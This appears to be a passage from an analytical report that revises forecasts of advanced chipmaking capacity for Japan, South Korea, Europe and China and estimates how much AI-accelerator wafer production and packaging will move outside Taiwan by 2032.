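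Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026) puts projected state support for Rapidus above ¥3 trillion ($18.8 billion) by the end of fiscal 2027. That is more than the $17.5 billion in grants that Varadarajan and colleagues listed for Japan's entire chip industry in 2024. The government also plans to pay for factory buildings and equipment and hand them to Rapidus in exchange for shares. The industry ministry wants to invest another ¥400 billion in the company over the three years to fiscal 2029, partly to make commercial banks more willing to lend to it, according to Qazinform's *Japan govt to invest extra 400 billion yen in Rapidus*.

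The budget still looks low. Tom's Hardware put the total needed to reach 25,000 wafers a month, including development, at around ¥4 trillion, or about $25 billion. The usual estimate for 2nm capacity is $25 billion to $35 billion for 20,000 wafers a month, so capacity for 25,000 would cost $31 billion to $44 billion.

The delay alone has little effect on the forecast for 2032. If Rapidus started volume production as late as March 2029 and took two years to ramp up, it would still reach 25,000 wafers a month in 2031. The forecast depends more on whether Rapidus can make the process work and whether customers will order enough chips to justify the full 25,000. The state can finish the building and buy the tools, so some installed capacity is likely even if the process doesn't work and orders fall short.

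### TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto

The other Japanese project, TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, has much less technical risk but has become far smaller. It was originally meant to make 6nm, 12nm and 40nm chips. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) agreed to subsidise 48,000 wafers a month of capacity, excluding the 40nm lines, with the first shipments due between October and December 2027. Construction began in October 2025, with 6nm chips still the main product, according to TechNode's *TSMC begins construction of Kumamoto second fab with $13.9 billion investment* (2025).

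In February 2026, Wei told Japan's prime minister that the fab would make 3nm chips instead, because of demand for AI. Taiwan and Japan approved different capacities for it. Tseng and Shih (2026) reported in March, in *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*, that Taiwan's government had approved 15,000 wafers a month from 2028. In October, METI approved only 6,000 a month, with production starting in December 2028, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026).

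The figures may be consistent, because METI approved only a first phase and TSMC intends to add capacity if Japan provides more support. TSMC said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *TSMC plans 3nm semiconductor manufacturing at second Japan factory* that it would invest in phases according to market demand, assuming government support. METI's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes money for the fab.

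The subsidy is already generous. JawaPos' *TSMC Bakal Produksi Cip 3 Nanometer di Kumamoto*, citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo, puts first-phase investment at ¥1.70 trillion ($10.8 billion), of which METI will pay ¥645.1 billion, or 38%. Total investment could rise above $15.7 billion with enough support. If that would pay for all 15,000 wafers a month, the last 9,000 would cost about $5 billion, much less per wafer than the first 6,000. This is presumably because the first phase already covers the building, which TSMC would then have a good reason to fill.

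If Rapidus and the Kumamoto fab both reach their full planned size, Japan will have capacity for 40,000 wafers a month from the two projects. That would be 2.9% of the world total if the total is 1.4 million, or 2% if it is 2 million. If only the first phase at Kumamoto is built, the shares would be 2.2% and 1.6%. Without Rapidus, the full Kumamoto fab would give Japan about 1%.

The old plans come much closer to the forecast. Rapidus's 25,000 wafers a month and Kumamoto's 48,000 add up to 73,000, or 5.2% of 1.4 million. The match is partly coincidental, because some of the 48,000 would have been 12nm wafers, which don't count as advanced. Still, TSMC's move to a better process has probably reduced Japan's share of advanced wafers, but 6,000 wafers at 3nm may be more useful to Japan than several times as many at 6nm.

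The change also undermines SIA–BCG's forecast that Japan would have 5% of logic capacity between 10nm and 22nm. Kumamoto was the obvious source of that capacity, but its second fab will no longer make 12nm chips, and Newtalk reports that the first is to stop making 12nm and 16nm chips and concentrate on 22nm and 28nm.

### Samsung's lines in South Korea

South Korea already has a large advanced logic industry, nearly all of it Samsung's. The company began making 3nm chips at Hwaseong, south of Seoul, in 2022. It has more logic lines at Pyeongtaek, a newer campus where it also makes memory, and plans another large site at Yongin.

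SIA–BCG put South Korea's share of the world's advanced logic capacity at 31% in 2022, which would be about 200,000 wafers a month if the world total was then around 650,000. If Samsung neither adds nor closes any advanced logic capacity in South Korea by 2032, those 200,000 wafers a month would be 14% of a world total of 1.4 million, or 10% of 2 million.

On these numbers, the country's share can fall to 9% without closures only if world capacity reaches about 2.2 million. If world capacity stays below that, SIA–BCG's figure is too low even if the country adds no capacity.

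However, the starting share may be too high. Applying TrendForce's 11% for 2024 to SEMI's total for that year gives about 94,000 wafers a month, less than half of what SIA–BCG's figure implies. If that capacity stayed flat, it would be 7% of a total of 1.4 million wafers a month, or 5% of 2 million. The true starting point is probably between the TrendForce and SIA–BCG figures.

South Korea plans to build many fabs, but much of the new space could go to memory. The government's January 2024 plan has 16 fabs in the Gyeonggi cluster that SIA–BCG took into account. Three are for research, SK Hynix's four are for memory, Samsung's three at Pyeongtaek can make memory or logic, and Samsung planned its six at Yongin mainly for logic. Samsung's Yongin fabs are due last, with the first expected around the end of the decade, so they can add little capacity by 2032.

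A company can decide quite late whether to fill an empty clean room with logic or memory tools. Samsung now has a strong reason to choose memory, which earns nearly all its profit. Korean newspapers have reported that Samsung gave DRAM some of the space it had planned for foundry lines in its fourth Pyeongtaek fab.

Varadarajan and colleagues made a similar forecast before the current memory shortage. They expected South Korea's share of DRAM capacity to rise from 52% to 57% and its total chipmaking capacity to grow by more than 80% by 2032.

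Samsung also had little need to build logic lines in South Korea while its foundry was half idle. Orders have since recovered, so it may need to expand, but its new fab in Taylor, Texas, will take much of the work that would otherwise justify a new line there.

A 9% share therefore still looks about right, although anything from 5% to 14% is possible. That range comes more from uncertainty about Samsung's current capacity than about what it will build.

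### Europe without Magdeburg

Most of Europe's forecast depended on Intel. Varadarajan and colleagues counted seven major European fab investments announced since 2020, with most of the new capacity in eastern Germany, at Magdeburg and Dresden. Of the projects they name, only Intel's Magdeburg site would have made logic newer than 10nm. The others are for power chips, sensors, car chips and older logic.

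Intel already makes advanced logic chips at Fab 34 in Leixlip, near Dublin. The plant began volume production on Intel 4, which uses extreme-ultraviolet machines, in September 2023 and has since added Intel 3, which Intel uses for server processors. SIA–BCG's figure of 0% for Europe in 2022 was therefore correct, but Europe had some capacity by the time the report came out.

Intel doesn't publish Leixlip's capacity. If it is 30,000 wafers a month, Europe would have about 2% of a world total of 1.4 million, or 1.5% of 2 million. Leixlip alone would need at least 84,000 to reach SIA–BCG's forecast of 6%, more than TSMC plans for any single fab in Arizona. With two 30,000-wafer fabs at Magdeburg, Europe's total would be 90,000, or 6.4% of 1.4 million. Those fab sizes are guesses, but they suggest that SIA–BCG's forecast included both Magdeburg fabs.

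Intel announced the Magdeburg project in 2022, put it on hold in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. Germany had offered almost €10 billion in subsidies, but Intel was short of cash and didn't have the customers to fill another pair of fabs. Demand for its server processors has since risen well above supply, which should keep Leixlip busy, but Intel has sites in Arizona and Ohio to finish before it needs one in Germany.

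TSMC's Dresden fab, which it owns jointly with the European chipmakers Bosch, Infineon and NXP, can't replace Magdeburg in the below-10nm category because it will make chips at nodes from 28nm down to 12nm. It is due to start production in late 2027 and eventually process 40,000 wafers a month. TrendForce's wider class begins at 16nm, so some of its wafers would raise Europe's share in TrendForce's count but not in SIA–BCG's.

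The Dresden fab suits European customers better than a 2nm fab would. Carmakers and industrial equipment makers buy large numbers of these older chips, and a shortage of them stopped car production lines in 2021. Europe has few companies that design leading-edge processors, so a 2nm fab there would have to win most of its orders from American firms.

The EU's goal is much higher than any of these figures. In 2021, the European Commission proposed that Europe produce at least 20% of the world's chips by value by 2030, and the European Chips Act of 2023 was meant to help reach that target. In April 2025, the European Court of Auditors concluded that the law was very unlikely to be enough, citing the Commission's own forecast that Europe's share would rise only from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030.

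The 20% and the 11.7% are shares of the whole chip market by value, including the power chips and car chips in which European companies are strong. Europe could have 11.7% of that market without making any advanced logic, so the gap between 11.7% and SIA–BCG's 6% reflects different measures rather than a disagreement between forecasters.

The auditors also warned that the programme relied on a few very large projects, so one cancellation could do a lot of damage. Intel cancelled its Magdeburg project three months later.

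In September 2025, the Commission opened a consultation on a successor to the Chips Act, usually called Chips Act 2.0. Such a law could help pay for a European 2nm fab, but probably too late for this forecast. Before breaking ground, a company would need to choose a site, find customers and get its subsidy approved. TSMC's Dresden fab took about a year to go from investment decision to groundbreaking, even with willing partners and an established chip industry nearby. About 2% is a more realistic figure for Europe in 2032 than 6%.

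### China's advanced capacity

Of the four, only China's forecast now looks clearly too low. A 2% share would be 28,000 to 40,000 wafers a month, and SMIC may already have that much capacity.

Extreme-ultraviolet machines can print very fine patterns in a single pass. SMIC has to use older deep-ultraviolet machines, which use a longer wavelength and can't print lines as close together in one pass. It therefore splits the pattern for one layer among several masks and prints them one after another, aligning each pass with the last to within a few nanometres. Each extra pass takes machine time, so the same machines can process fewer wafers. It also adds a chance of error, so more of the chips on each wafer fail.

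TSMC's first 7nm process, in volume production from 2018, also used no extreme-ultraviolet machines. SMIC's 7nm chips became widely known in 2023, when one appeared in a Huawei phone. In December 2025, the analysis firm TechInsights identified a newer SMIC process, roughly 5nm-class, in another Huawei phone chip. Making chips this fine without those machines takes still more patterning passes, so good yields are harder to reach.

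SMIC doesn't disclose its capacity at these nodes. Outside estimates for 2025 ranged from under 20,000 wafers a month to around 50,000, partly because some analysts counted installed tools and others inferred capacity from the number of chips Huawei sold. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026 and that new plants dedicated to Huawei would add more.

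If SMIC started from 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month and doubled its capacity as planned, it would now have 40,000 to 100,000. Even if China added nothing between 2026 and 2032, that would be 3% to 7% of a world total of 1.4 million, or 2% to 5% of 2 million. The plan may have slipped, but SMIC would have to fall far short of it for the 2% forecast to be right.

In the SIA–BCG forecast, Varadarajan and colleagues expected China's share of logic capacity between 10nm and 22nm to triple, and listed new SMIC fabs in Shanghai, Tianjin and Shenzhen. Many of the tools in a 14nm line can also make 7nm chips, though more slowly. China can therefore convert some of this capacity to nodes below 10nm without building a new fab, if Chinese chip designers are willing to pay for it. They have few alternatives because export controls restrict their access to TSMC.

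SMIC's growth still has limits. The export controls also cover some of the better deep-ultraviolet machines and could be extended to the spare parts and servicing that keep older ones running. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine that had not yet made a working chip. It is unlikely to add much volume by 2032.

Capacity figures also overstate what China can produce, because a larger share of SMIC's chips are defective than TSMC's, and the working ones are a generation or more behind. China could have 5% of the world's advanced capacity in 2032 but a much smaller share of its useful computing power.

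A reasonable central estimate for China's capacity share is about 5%, since some further expansion after 2026 is likely. With 2% each for Japan and Europe and 9% for South Korea, the four regions would have around 18% of advanced logic capacity in 2032, compared with 22% in the SIA–BCG forecast.

| Region | SIA–BCG forecast for 2032 | Fabs that would supply it | Status in December 2026 | Likely revision |
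|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 5% | Rapidus in Hokkaido; TSMC's second Kumamoto fab | Rapidus has delayed its AI chips and reportedly has no working SRAM; Kumamoto due to start in December 2028 with 6,000 wafers a month | down, to about 2% |
| South Korea | 9% | Samsung at Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek; Yongin later | existing lines in production; memory is competing for new space | little change, but very uncertain |
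| Europe | 6% | Intel at Leixlip and Magdeburg | Leixlip in production; Magdeburg cancelled; Dresden will make only older nodes | down, to about 2% |
| China | 2% | SMIC and plants dedicated to Huawei | making 7nm and 5nm-class chips without extreme-ultraviolet machines; capacity undisclosed | up, to about 5% |

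## How far Taiwan's share of AI chip production may fall

A country's share of capacity at nodes newer than 10nm is a poor guide to how many AI chips it makes, because accelerators use only a small part of that capacity. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, expects companies to ship 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Suppose each one contains two large processor dies (separate pieces of silicon), 60 dies fit on a wafer and 70% of them work:

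26 million × 2 ÷ (60 × 0.7) ≈ 1.24 million wafers a year

That is about 103,000 wafers a month, or 8% of the roughly 1.27 million that SEMI's totals imply for 7nm and below in 2027. The estimate is rough because some accelerators have one large die and others have four. Phone, PC and server processors take most of the rest. A country could therefore have a quarter of the world's advanced capacity and make almost no accelerators. Intel's 18A lines, for example, add to American capacity but so far make mainly laptop and server processors.

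### The nodes accelerators use

Accelerators also use only a few nodes at a time. The table gives the node of the main processor dies.

| Accelerator | Main years | Node |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2025–2026 | 4nm |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026–2027 | 3nm |
| Nvidia Feynman | from 2028 | A16, by press reports |
| AMD MI350 series | 2025–2026 | 3nm |
| AMD MI400 series | 2026–2027 | 2nm |
| AMD MI500 series | from 2027 | 2nm |
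| Amazon Trainium 3 | 2026–2027 | 3nm |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 2026–2027 | 3nm |
| Google's current TPUs | 2026–2027 | 3nm, by press reports |

TSMC's only operating fab in Arizona makes 4nm chips, which most accelerator designers are moving away from. Arizona's share of accelerator wafers may therefore fall before it rises. If TSMC can make 200,000 5nm and 4nm wafers a month in Taiwan, as assumed earlier, Arizona's 20,000 are about 9% of the company's total for those two processes. If half of all accelerator wafers were 4nm at the end of 2026, about 4.5% of all accelerator wafers would come from Arizona. A year later, if a quarter were 4nm and 60% were 3nm, Arizona's share would fall to about 3.6%, because its 3nm fab would have been in production for only four months.

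Accelerators also compete with other chips for the same production lines. Nvidia is TSMC's largest customer, closely followed by Apple, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). Both now want 3nm wafers, and TSMC's target for that node was 165,000 a month in March, Zeng reported. That is less than the 200,000 Lien Hsien-ming gave for 2026.

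Server processors are adding to the competition. In June, 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* reported that a Taiwanese brokerage expects demand for them to push TSMC's shortage to 15–20% in 2027. The brokerage also expects TSMC to raise wafer prices by about 10% for AI and other high-performance chips but only 5% for consumer chips. AI companies seem willing to pay the higher prices, so they may well get a growing share of the capacity of any new line, wherever it is.

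### What companies plan to make in Arizona

Nvidia announced in April 2025 that TSMC had started making Blackwell chips in Phoenix. In October 2025, Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer from the fab. It also said it planned to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States within four years. That sum is the value of complete systems, so it can't be converted into a share of wafers.

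Neither company has published how many Blackwell wafers come from Arizona, but the number is probably small. By the earlier rough estimate, Apple's orders alone take up nearly 17,000 of the about 20,000 wafers the fab can make each month, and AMD's server processors take up some of the rest. Unless TSMC has already expanded the fab, Nvidia is getting at most a few thousand a month.

AMD's plans for Arizona are the most detailed. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), AMD has validated its fifth-generation EPYC server processors there and plans to make the sixth generation on Arizona's 2nm lines. It also plans to use A14 in Arizona for future high-performance computing products, but hasn't named them or given a date. EPYC processors are often used alongside accelerators in AI servers, but they aren't accelerators. AMD might later make its MI series accelerators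 in Arizona, but it hasn't announced plans to.

Samsung makes or will make a few AI chips outside Taiwan, including Tesla's in Texas. Zeng lists an Nvidia accelerator among Samsung's orders. This is the Groq 3 LPU, a chip for running AI models, which Samsung probably makes on its 4nm lines in South Korea.

### Two ways to count an AI chip made abroad

Most accelerators cannot be used until another plant has joined their dies to memory. TSMC's main method for doing this is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". In the "chip on wafer" step, machines place processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with dense wiring. In the "on substrate" step, they mount the assembly on a board that connects it to the rest of the server.

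TSMC does all of its own advanced packaging in Taiwan, so it has to fly wafers there from Arizona, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*. By April 2026 Apple and Nvidia had begun buying chips from Arizona, but many still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to a Reuters report relayed in 聯合新聞網's *台積電高層：擬2029年前在亞利桑那州啟用晶片封裝廠*. A Blackwell chip can therefore count as American in a forecast of wafer capacity and still depend on a packaging plant in Taiwan.

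This calls for two separate measures:

- **Wafers made abroad** is the share of all accelerator wafers that fabs outside Taiwan process.
- **Accelerators finished abroad** is the share of accelerators that companies both fabricate and package outside Taiwan.

The share of AI chips fabricated and packaged entirely outside Taiwan can't exceed either the share of wafers processed abroad or the share of packaging done abroad. If foreign fabs process 20% of accelerator wafers and foreign plants can package 12% of accelerators, at most 12% can be made entirely abroad. The actual share could be much lower, and would be zero if the foreign plants packaged only dies from Taiwan.

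Wafer production outside Taiwan is the better measure of where the difficult manufacturing takes place. The output of finished accelerators outside Taiwan matters more for judging the effects of a blockade or an earthquake, at least in the first months, because new packaging lines take time to equip. A country that finishes accelerators still can't necessarily make them alone, since the memory, for example, comes mostly from South Korea.

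### Packaging capacity in Taiwan

TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity has grown much faster than any fab's capacity. Suppliers quoted in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) put it at a little over 30,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 70,000 in 2025. They expected more than 130,000 by the end of 2026, compared with the 110,000 originally planned. Estimates for later years differ.

| End of year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) |
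|---|---|
| 2024 | a little over 30,000 |
| 2025 | 70,000 |
| 2026 | 130,000 |
| 2027 | 180,000 to 200,000, with some hoping for 240,000 to 260,000 |
| 2028 | 220,000 to 260,000 |

The lower figures for 2027 and 2028 come from the brokerage that forecast the wafer shortage. In February, it had forecast capacity of 170,000 for the end of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI 加速器需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預期*. The 200,000 figure is market talk, which Chen (2026) described as a minimum in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. Chen added that equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive and that TSMC had not yet divided the orders among suppliers. The 260,000 figure for 2028 comes from Taiwanese press reports relayed by TecnoAndroid and includes some capacity in Arizona.

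Even this growth may not meet demand. DIGITIMES expects customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, or about 180,000 a month. If capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month during the year, it will average 165,000 a month. Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that Wei was already calling CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July.

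A CoWoS wafer is a different unit from a wafer in a fab. DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8% of the 26 million accelerators, or about 22 million, so each CoWoS wafer would yield about ten accelerators. Fewer will fit as packages get larger. A reticle, the largest area a machine can print in one step, is 858 square millimetres. TSMC now makes CoWoS packages of 5.5 reticles and plans packages of 14 reticles in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. By area alone, a 300mm wafer has room for about 15 of the smaller packages but fewer than six of the larger ones. TSMC could therefore double its CoWoS capacity and still package fewer accelerators than before, though each would contain far more silicon.

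### Packaging plants in Arizona

Zhang said TSMC planned to have CoWoS and 3D stacking at its first packaging plant in Arizona before 2029, but the company has not given a production volume. TSMC had considered starting with a newer method that uses large rectangular panels instead of round wafers, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*. It chose CoWoS and 3D stacking because Nvidia and AMD want them now.

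Amkor, an American packaging company, should be ready earlier. It plans to finish its first Arizona building by mid-2027 and begin production in early 2028. Amkor announced a second phase in September 2026, after customers committed to more than the first phase could hold.

| Arizona plant | Production | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| Amkor, phase 1 | early 2028 | 33,000 square metres of cleanroom |
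| Amkor, phase 2 | after construction from late 2027 to the end of 2029 | 60,000 square metres of cleanroom |
| TSMC, first plant | before 2029 | none |
| TSMC, second plant | no date | none |
| SPIL, part of Taiwan's ASE | no date | none |

Amkor hasn't said how many wafers the cleanrooms will handle. DIGITIMES expects Amkor's CoWoS-type capacity to reach 20,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, but that must be at other sites if Arizona opens in 2028. If the first Arizona phase eventually reached 20,000 wafers a month too, it would have about 8% of the capacity TSMC expects to have by the end of 2028.

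Amkor will use some of its space to package chips other than accelerators. 聯合新聞網 reported that Amkor would package chips with the method Apple uses for its own processors, while Amkor and SPIL would both build lines for the "on substrate" step of CoWoS. Those lines would take over the easier second half of the work from TSMC's Arizona plant, but TSMC would still have to do the harder first half.

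Nvidia agreed in July to prepay Amkor $1.5 billion to expand packaging and testing in Arizona (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*). TSMC and Amkor also signed a ten-year agreement on packaging there (Chen 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Amkor's whole Arizona campus will cost about $12 billion. TSMC would spend about the same amount on advanced packaging in 2026 alone, based on the brokerage's February report, which put advanced packaging at 20% of TSMC's capital spending that year.

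Intel's EMIB is a larger alternative in the short run. It connects dies with small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of a full interposer, and Intel does this packaging mainly in New Mexico and Malaysia. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid estimate that the newest version of EMIB will have capacity equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use EMIB for some Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027 and Google to adopt it for its TPU v9 in the first half of 2028.

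Packaging capacity outside Taiwan would be about 70,000 a month at the end of 2028, counting Intel's capacity, Amkor's existing 20,000 and perhaps another 10,000 in Arizona. TSMC would have around 240,000, nearly all of it in Taiwan, and ASE another 45,000. About a fifth of the total would therefore be outside Taiwan, if all of Amkor's existing 20,000 is. That is more than the likely share of accelerator wafers made abroad, so on paper wafer supply would limit production outside Taiwan more than packaging would.

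DIGITIMES expects Amkor's new packaging orders to be for server processors rather than accelerators, and the dies that Intel packages for Amazon and Google will come mostly from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. TSMC will have to fly many of its Arizona accelerator wafers to Taiwan for packaging until its own packaging plant in Arizona is running.

### An estimate for 2028, 2030 and 2032

The figures below are an original estimate, not a published forecast. They leave out Chinese accelerators. For each node, the calculation multiplies the node's share of accelerator wafers by the fraction of TSMC's capacity at that node that is outside Taiwan, and then adds up the results:

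wafers made abroad = Σ (node's share of accelerator wafers × fraction of the node made abroad)

Samsung and Intel have no fabs in Taiwan, so all of their accelerator wafers count as made abroad. The assumed shares are:

| Share of accelerator wafers | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 4nm | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| TSMC, 3nm | 55% | 25% | 10% |
| TSMC, 2nm and newer | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Samsung and Intel, all nodes | 5% | 10% | 10% |

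The shares for 2028 are based on the product plans above, and those for later years are guesses. The 10% for Samsung and Intel assumes they win a few more designs like Tesla's but no large Nvidia order.

In the first of three cases, TSMC's overseas fabs open on schedule. In the delayed case, every overseas fab that hasn't yet opened is a year late, in line with the record of TSMC's second Arizona fab. In the third, the overseas fabs open on schedule but TSMC expands faster in Taiwan. The table shows how much of TSMC's total capacity is outside Taiwan, in thousands of wafers a month at the end of the year.

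| Node and case | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4nm, all cases | 20 of 220 (9%) | 20 of 220 (9%) | 20 of 220 (9%) |
| 3nm, on schedule | 20 of 260 (8%) | 36 of 296 (12%) | 36 of 296 (12%) |
| 3nm, a year late | 5 of 245 (2%) | 33 of 293 (11%) | 36 of 296 (12%) |
| 3nm, Taiwan faster | 20 of 300 (7%) | 36 of 356 (10%) | 36 of 356 (10%) |
| 2nm and newer, on schedule | 0 of 330 (0%) | 50 of 450 (11%) | 110 of 590 (19%) |
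| 2nm and newer, a year late | 0 of 330 (0%) | 15 of 415 (4%) | 85 of 565 (15%) |
| 2nm and newer, Taiwan faster | 0 of 405 (0%) | 50 of 585 (9%) | 110 of 820 (13%) |

The Arizona figures are the earlier estimates, split by node. Kumamoto adds the 6,000 wafers a month that Japan has approved. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that TSMC plans to move tools into the third Arizona fab in September 2027, which fits the assumption that the fab starts production at the end of 2028.

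Taiwan's 3nm capacity starts at Lien's figure of 200,000. With the two new Tainan fabs, it reaches 240,000 in 2028 and 260,000 in 2030, or 280,000 and 320,000 in the faster case. It then stays level.

Taiwan's 2nm capacity is less certain, and the earlier projections for 2028 were about 260,000 and 405,000 wafers a month. The on-schedule and delayed cases use 330,000, roughly the midpoint, and assume 10% annual growth after that. The faster case uses 405,000 and assumes 15% annual growth.

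For 2030, with the fabs on schedule, the sum is 0.5% from 4nm, 3% from 3nm, 6.7% from 2nm and newer nodes, and 10% from Samsung and Intel, or about 20%. The full results are:

| Accelerator wafers made outside Taiwan | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas fabs on schedule | 10% | 20% | 26% |
| Overseas fabs a year late | 7% | 15% | 23% |
| Taiwan expands faster | 10% | 18% | 22% |

Taiwan would still process about three-quarters of accelerator wafers in 2032, compared with roughly 95% today. A one-year delay has the largest effect in 2030, when several Arizona fabs are due to be partway through ramping up production. By 2032, faster expansion in Taiwan would limit the share made abroad slightly more than a delay would.

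The estimate of accelerators finished abroad also assumes that plants outside Taiwan package 80% of the accelerators that Samsung and Intel make. It assumes that these plants package 10% of TSMC's overseas accelerator wafers in 2028, 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2032, or 0%, 25% and 60% if the packaging plants are late too.

| Accelerators fabricated and packaged outside Taiwan | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
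| Overseas plants on schedule | 5% | 13% | 20% |
| Overseas plants a year late | 4% | 9% | 16% |
| Taiwan expands faster | 4% | 12% | 17% |

In 2028 nearly all of these would be Samsung's or Intel's, so buyers of Nvidia's or Google's main chips would still depend almost entirely on Taiwan.

The calculation's least certain assumption is that accelerators take the same share of Arizona's lines as of Taiwan's at each node. If they took half that share, because Apple and AMD's server processors had priority, the on-schedule figure for 2032 would be 18% instead of 26%. If they took twice that share, it would be 42%. This range is much wider than the range across the three cases.

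Fab size matters less. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)* lists an extra 20,000 wafers a month of 5nm capacity at the second Arizona fab that TSMC has not announced. Including this capacity would raise the 2028 figure by less than one percentage point.

### Chinese accelerators

Chinese accelerators should be counted separately because Chinese companies make them under export controls and mostly for Chinese buyers. Including them in the total would lower Taiwan's share without making any more chips available to American or European buyers.

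If SMIC has capacity for 70,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below, the middle of the range given earlier, and uses a third of it for accelerators, that is about 23,000 wafers a month. Added to the 103,000 estimated for 2027, it would be 18% of the world total. (The 26 million accelerators may already include some Chinese ones, in which case the share would be higher.)

China's share of computing power would be far smaller than its share of wafers, because SMIC has lower yields and uses older processes. If SMIC gets half as many good dies from each wafer as other chipmakers do, and each die does a third as much work (both ratios are invented), China's 18% of wafers would provide less than 4% of the computing power.

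### Beside the published forecasts

The forecasts by SIA–BCG, TrendForce and Taiwan's economy ministry cover advanced capacity without separating out AI chips. SIA–BCG expects Taiwan to have 47% of advanced logic capacity in 2032, well below the 74% to 78% share of accelerator wafers estimated here. Much of the difference comes from capacity that accelerators barely use, such as Intel's lines and Samsung's older ones.

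Kung's forecast for TSMC's American fabs, 15% in 2030 and 20% in 2036, is closer to the on-schedule case. Excluding Samsung and Intel, that case has 11% of TSMC's accelerator wafers made outside Taiwan in 2030 and 18% in 2032. The 2030 figure is lower than Kung's because accelerators move to new nodes before Arizona has much capacity for them.

DIGITIMES comes closest to forecasting Taiwan's share of AI chip production, but its forecast is by company. If TSMC packages 85.8% of high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, all of them in Taiwan, then at most about 14% can be finished abroad that year. The share made entirely outside Taiwan must be smaller, because the 14% includes accelerators that ASE packages in Taiwan and others whose dies are made there.

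### What could make the share fall faster

The most likely cause is pressure from customers, which has already led TSMC to speed up its second Arizona fab. At the December ceremony, Wei joked to customers that he had no more wafers to share with them, UA.News reported. While wafers are this scarce, the customers that pay most, increasingly AI companies, can claim new lines in Arizona. That could push the share made abroad towards the 42% calculated above.

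Orders placed with Samsung or Intel would have a more direct effect. If their combined share of accelerator wafers in 2032 were 20% instead of 10%, the on-schedule figure would rise from 26% to 34%. One large customer could add those ten percentage points to their share. The brokerage forecast in February that Nvidia would book more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2027. If Nvidia also accounts for half of accelerator wafers, it could do so by moving a fifth of its production to Samsung.

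Intel's packaging business may help it win wafer orders. Once Amazon and Google have designed packages around Intel's EMIB technology, they'll know its engineers and will have one less reason to avoid its fabs. But ordering wafers from Intel is a big step up from ordering packaging, because a chip designer has to redo much of the physical design for a different process.

Tariffs have had little effect so far on where companies make accelerators, because American data centres are exempt. Ending the exemption would first change the economics of packaging. 聯合新聞網 reported that TSMC had timed its Arizona plant partly to avoid a duty of at least 15% on chips that it packages in Taiwan and sends back. A duty on finished accelerators would give customers a strong reason to have Arizona wafers packaged in Arizona, though they would have to pay it until the state had enough packaging lines.

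Power shortages could also slow Taiwan's expansion. Wei said in January that he was concerned about whether the power supply would meet TSMC's needs, according to LatestLY's *TSMC Advances Arizona Fab 2 Mass Production to Second Half of 2027*. The economy ministry replied that there was no need to worry and cited projections for 2032 without publishing the figures. If Taiwan's capacity at 2nm and newer stopped growing in 2030, the share of accelerator wafers made abroad in 2032 would rise only from 26% to about 28%.

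### What could make it fall more slowly

New nodes enter production first in Taiwan, and AI companies increasingly want them early. If press reports about Feynman are right, Nvidia will use A16 soon after its introduction rather than waiting for the process to mature, as it did with 4nm and 3nm. Arizona's first fab for A16 will open in 2028 at the earliest.

A14 could widen the gap in the early 2030s. Suppose that in 2032 A14 makes up half of TSMC's accelerator wafers at 2nm and newer and half of its Taiwanese capacity at those nodes, and that Arizona makes none. The on-schedule figure would fall only from 26% to 24%, because Arizona would have a larger share of the remaining 2nm and A16 capacity. But if A14 made up three-quarters of those accelerator wafers, the figure would fall below 18%. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on when TSMC installs A14 tools in Arizona.

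Packaging has the same problem. The brokerage expects TSMC's new plant in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, to make the 9.5-reticle packages due in 2027, and panel-based packaging to enter production in 2028 or 2029. If TSMC's Arizona packaging plant opens with 2026 CoWoS technology, it may be unable to package the largest accelerators of 2029, even when the fab next door makes their wafers. TSMC could equip the plant with newer machines, but those are in short supply and the Taiwanese plants need them too.

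Fabs in Arizona may also keep making products other than AI chips. Apple was the first customer there, and AMD has announced server processors on 2nm. Neither company will readily give up production lines it has qualified, particularly if American-made chips help it in dealing with the US government.

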